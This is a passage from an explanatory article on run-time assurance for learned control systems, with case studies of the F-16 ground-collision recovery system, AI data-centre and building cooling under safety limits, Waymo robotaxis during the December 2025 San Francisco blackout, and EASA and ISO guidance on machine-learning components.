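The backup can even be an unverified neural network. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the system saves the last backup plan that passed the check. If the next plan fails, the system follows the saved one to a safe state.

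Run-time assurance can also protect a human controller. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000. An automatic system predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues classify this system as a Simplex design that simulates its backup manoeuvre.

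### Cooling data centres and other buildings

In 2016, Google and DeepMind, its AI company, began using neural networks to recommend data-centre cooling settings, which operators applied by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a newer system that was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres by August 2018.

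Every five minutes, the networks received readings from thousands of sensors and predicted the effects of many possible actions. The system discarded actions in which it had low confidence. Of the remaining actions that met the operators' limits, it chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The data centre's control system checked the action against its own limits before applying it. If the AI system broke a limit, control switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also return to the conventional rules at any time.

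When AI control launched, energy efficiency was 12% better than before, and nine months later it was around 30% better. Because the comparison is with past performance, other changes in the data centres may have contributed.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) provides stronger evidence from a university and a mixed-use commercial building. At each site, a related learned system and a rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days for three months. The learned system used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that these are two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

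The sensors in these buildings had many of the faults that engine controllers check for, including missing, stuck and physically impossible readings. Software detected many of these faults and filled short gaps with earlier readings. Engineers found others only by watching the system's performance, or after the building had switched the system off.

The learned part consisted of ten networks that differed in their initial weights and the order of their training data. For each action, the system took the average of their predictions and the standard deviation σ, and accepted the action only if

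average prediction + σ ≤ limit

Suppose the limit for the chilled water is 7.2 °C and the networks predict 6.9 °C on average. The action passes if σ is 0.2 °C but fails if σ is 0.5 °C. The system normally also preferred actions on which the networks agreed about energy use. About 5% of the time it instead favoured actions on which they disagreed, to collect data about them, but it still chose only from actions that had passed the limits.

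Luo and colleagues used 59 limits on actions, such as the lowest allowed temperature setting, and 24 on future measurements, such as the water temperature over the next 15 minutes. The action limits were certain to hold because the software could check them exactly. The measurement limits held only if the networks' predictions were good enough, so an extrapolation error could lead the system to violate them, but not the action limits.

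The rule-based controller took over if the system exceeded a limit by too much or if no action passed. Staff at Google, DeepMind or Trane, the building-management company, could also switch the learned system off.

The disagreement check would probably have missed one serious error. Most of the early training data came from the rule-based controller, which rarely varied some of its settings, so the networks learned to ignore those settings. Ten networks that ignore a setting can easily make similar predictions about its effect. Luo and colleagues found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling experts expected. They chose more suitable inputs for the networks and later trained them only on data from the learned system's own operation, even though the rule-based controller had produced about ten times as much.

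### A power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Waymo's driverless taxis in the city were already designed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go.

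According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they also sent a burst of confirmation requests that created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for answers that they added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. As the outage continued and city officials asked people to stay off the roads, Waymo paused its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

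Waymo did not give the number of requests or the waiting times, but an invented example shows how quickly such a queue can grow. Suppose 20 people each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, 10 requests arrive each minute and almost every car gets an answer at once. If an outage raises this to 60 a minute, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes.

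When a single car reaches a dark traffic signal, asking a person is a sensible precaution that adds a short delay. The plan fails when one event makes many cars ask at the same time, just as voting fails when the same ice blocks two sensors. An OOD detector in each car might not have helped either, because Waymo had planned for a single dark signal, but the number of them across the city was unusual.

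A stopped car can also prevent other cars from recovering. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street might have required moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a system that treats each vehicle as independent.

Waymo said on 23 December that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It announced an update that would give the cars information about regional power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better emergency plans and updated training for first responders. Smart Cities Dive reported on 5 January 2026 that Waymo was rolling out the update.

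Information about the outage helps a car just as the air temperature helps an engine controller interpret a very cold coolant reading. But fewer requests also mean people check fewer crossings. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but they don't show how well the cars would have done alone, because a person may have confirmed some of them.

A car that pulls over and parks needs less help from people than one that waits for an answer, so more cars can do it at once. Each car still needs free space at the roadside, so engineers need to test a fallback with the whole fleet using it, as well as with one car.

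### What aviation and automotive rules ask for

In its 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says developers should define in advance a learned component's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which the component is meant to operate. This domain guides both the choice of training data and the monitoring of data in service. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

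EASA also asks for a way to monitor whether operating conditions stay within that domain, and for an indication of how much confidence to place in the component's output. Developers have to choose the methods that meet these objectives.

As an invented example, the domain for a camera system that finds runways might include daylight, visibility above 5 kilometres and a height of 50 to 300 metres. An aircraft can measure all three, so a monitor can apply ordinary range checks. The monitor would still accept a runway with unfamiliar markings unless the developer had included markings in the domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a whole system into a domain for one learned component.

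The 2024 document is guidance, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed. *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), a notice from the Czech aviation authority (CAA), records that EASA published a formal proposal for detailed specifications on 10 November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the general framework to each area of aviation. In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA again asks for evidence that a system works safely within its declared domain, including robustness tests and performance monitoring.

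In December 2024, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts existing road vehicle safety standards to components that use AI. It covers training data, design, testing and safety measures during operation. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

### What tight limits cost

Every check that blocks bad outputs also blocks some good ones. In the earlier fuel example, the engine really was cold and the network was nearly right, but the range check overrode it.

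Limits similarly reduced the benefit of learned control in the cooling systems. Gamble and Gao write that Google kept its system within a narrow operating range, giving up some energy savings for safety, and planned to widen the range later. Luo and colleagues several times found the rule-based controller taking actions that the learned system would also have chosen if the limits had allowed it. They worked with Trane to relax those limits.

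A limit can also apply to the wrong quantity. In one building, the water leaving the chillers had to measure 45 °F (7.2 °C) or lower in the shared pipe. The chillers' own sensors read 2 °F higher than the one in the pipe, so the learned system set the chillers to 47 °F and got water at 45 °F. A rule that capped the chiller setting at 45 °F would have prevented this efficient choice. But it would also have given some protection, because the 47 °F setting would have produced water at 47 °F if someone had then recalibrated the chiller sensors.

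Users may switch off a protection system that raises too many false alarms. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary recovery would probably make pilots switch it off. Hobbs and colleagues report that its designers therefore aimed for it to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained in which a recovery could still succeed.

How strict a fixed check should be depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose that using the rule-based controller for five minutes wastes $1 of electricity, and that overheating a server hall costs $100,000. The learned controller's action is then worth taking only if its chance of causing overheating is below 1 in 100,000. If the five-minute periods were independent, it would take almost three years without overheating to show with 95% confidence that the chance is that low. There are no records for conditions that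 have never occurred, so a strict limit can be reasonable even if the learned model would usually have done better.

Engineers can reduce unnecessary interventions by making the limits depend on conditions. In the braking example, a monitor that always assumes a wet road has to brake 68 metres from the wall at 20.2 m/s, even though 41 metres is enough on a dry one. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that calculates recoverable regions in advance for different conditions, combines them during operation, and can choose among several backup controllers. On a mobile robot, the system kept a learned controller safe, and each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most.

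A car using this approach would need a sensor to detect whether the road was wet. If the sensor reported a wet road as dry, the monitor would brake too late, so the sensor's readings would need their own checks.

Hobbs and colleagues advise against run-time assurance when a simple controller is good enough or when engineers can test the main controller exhaustively, because the extra parts add cost and can themselves fail.
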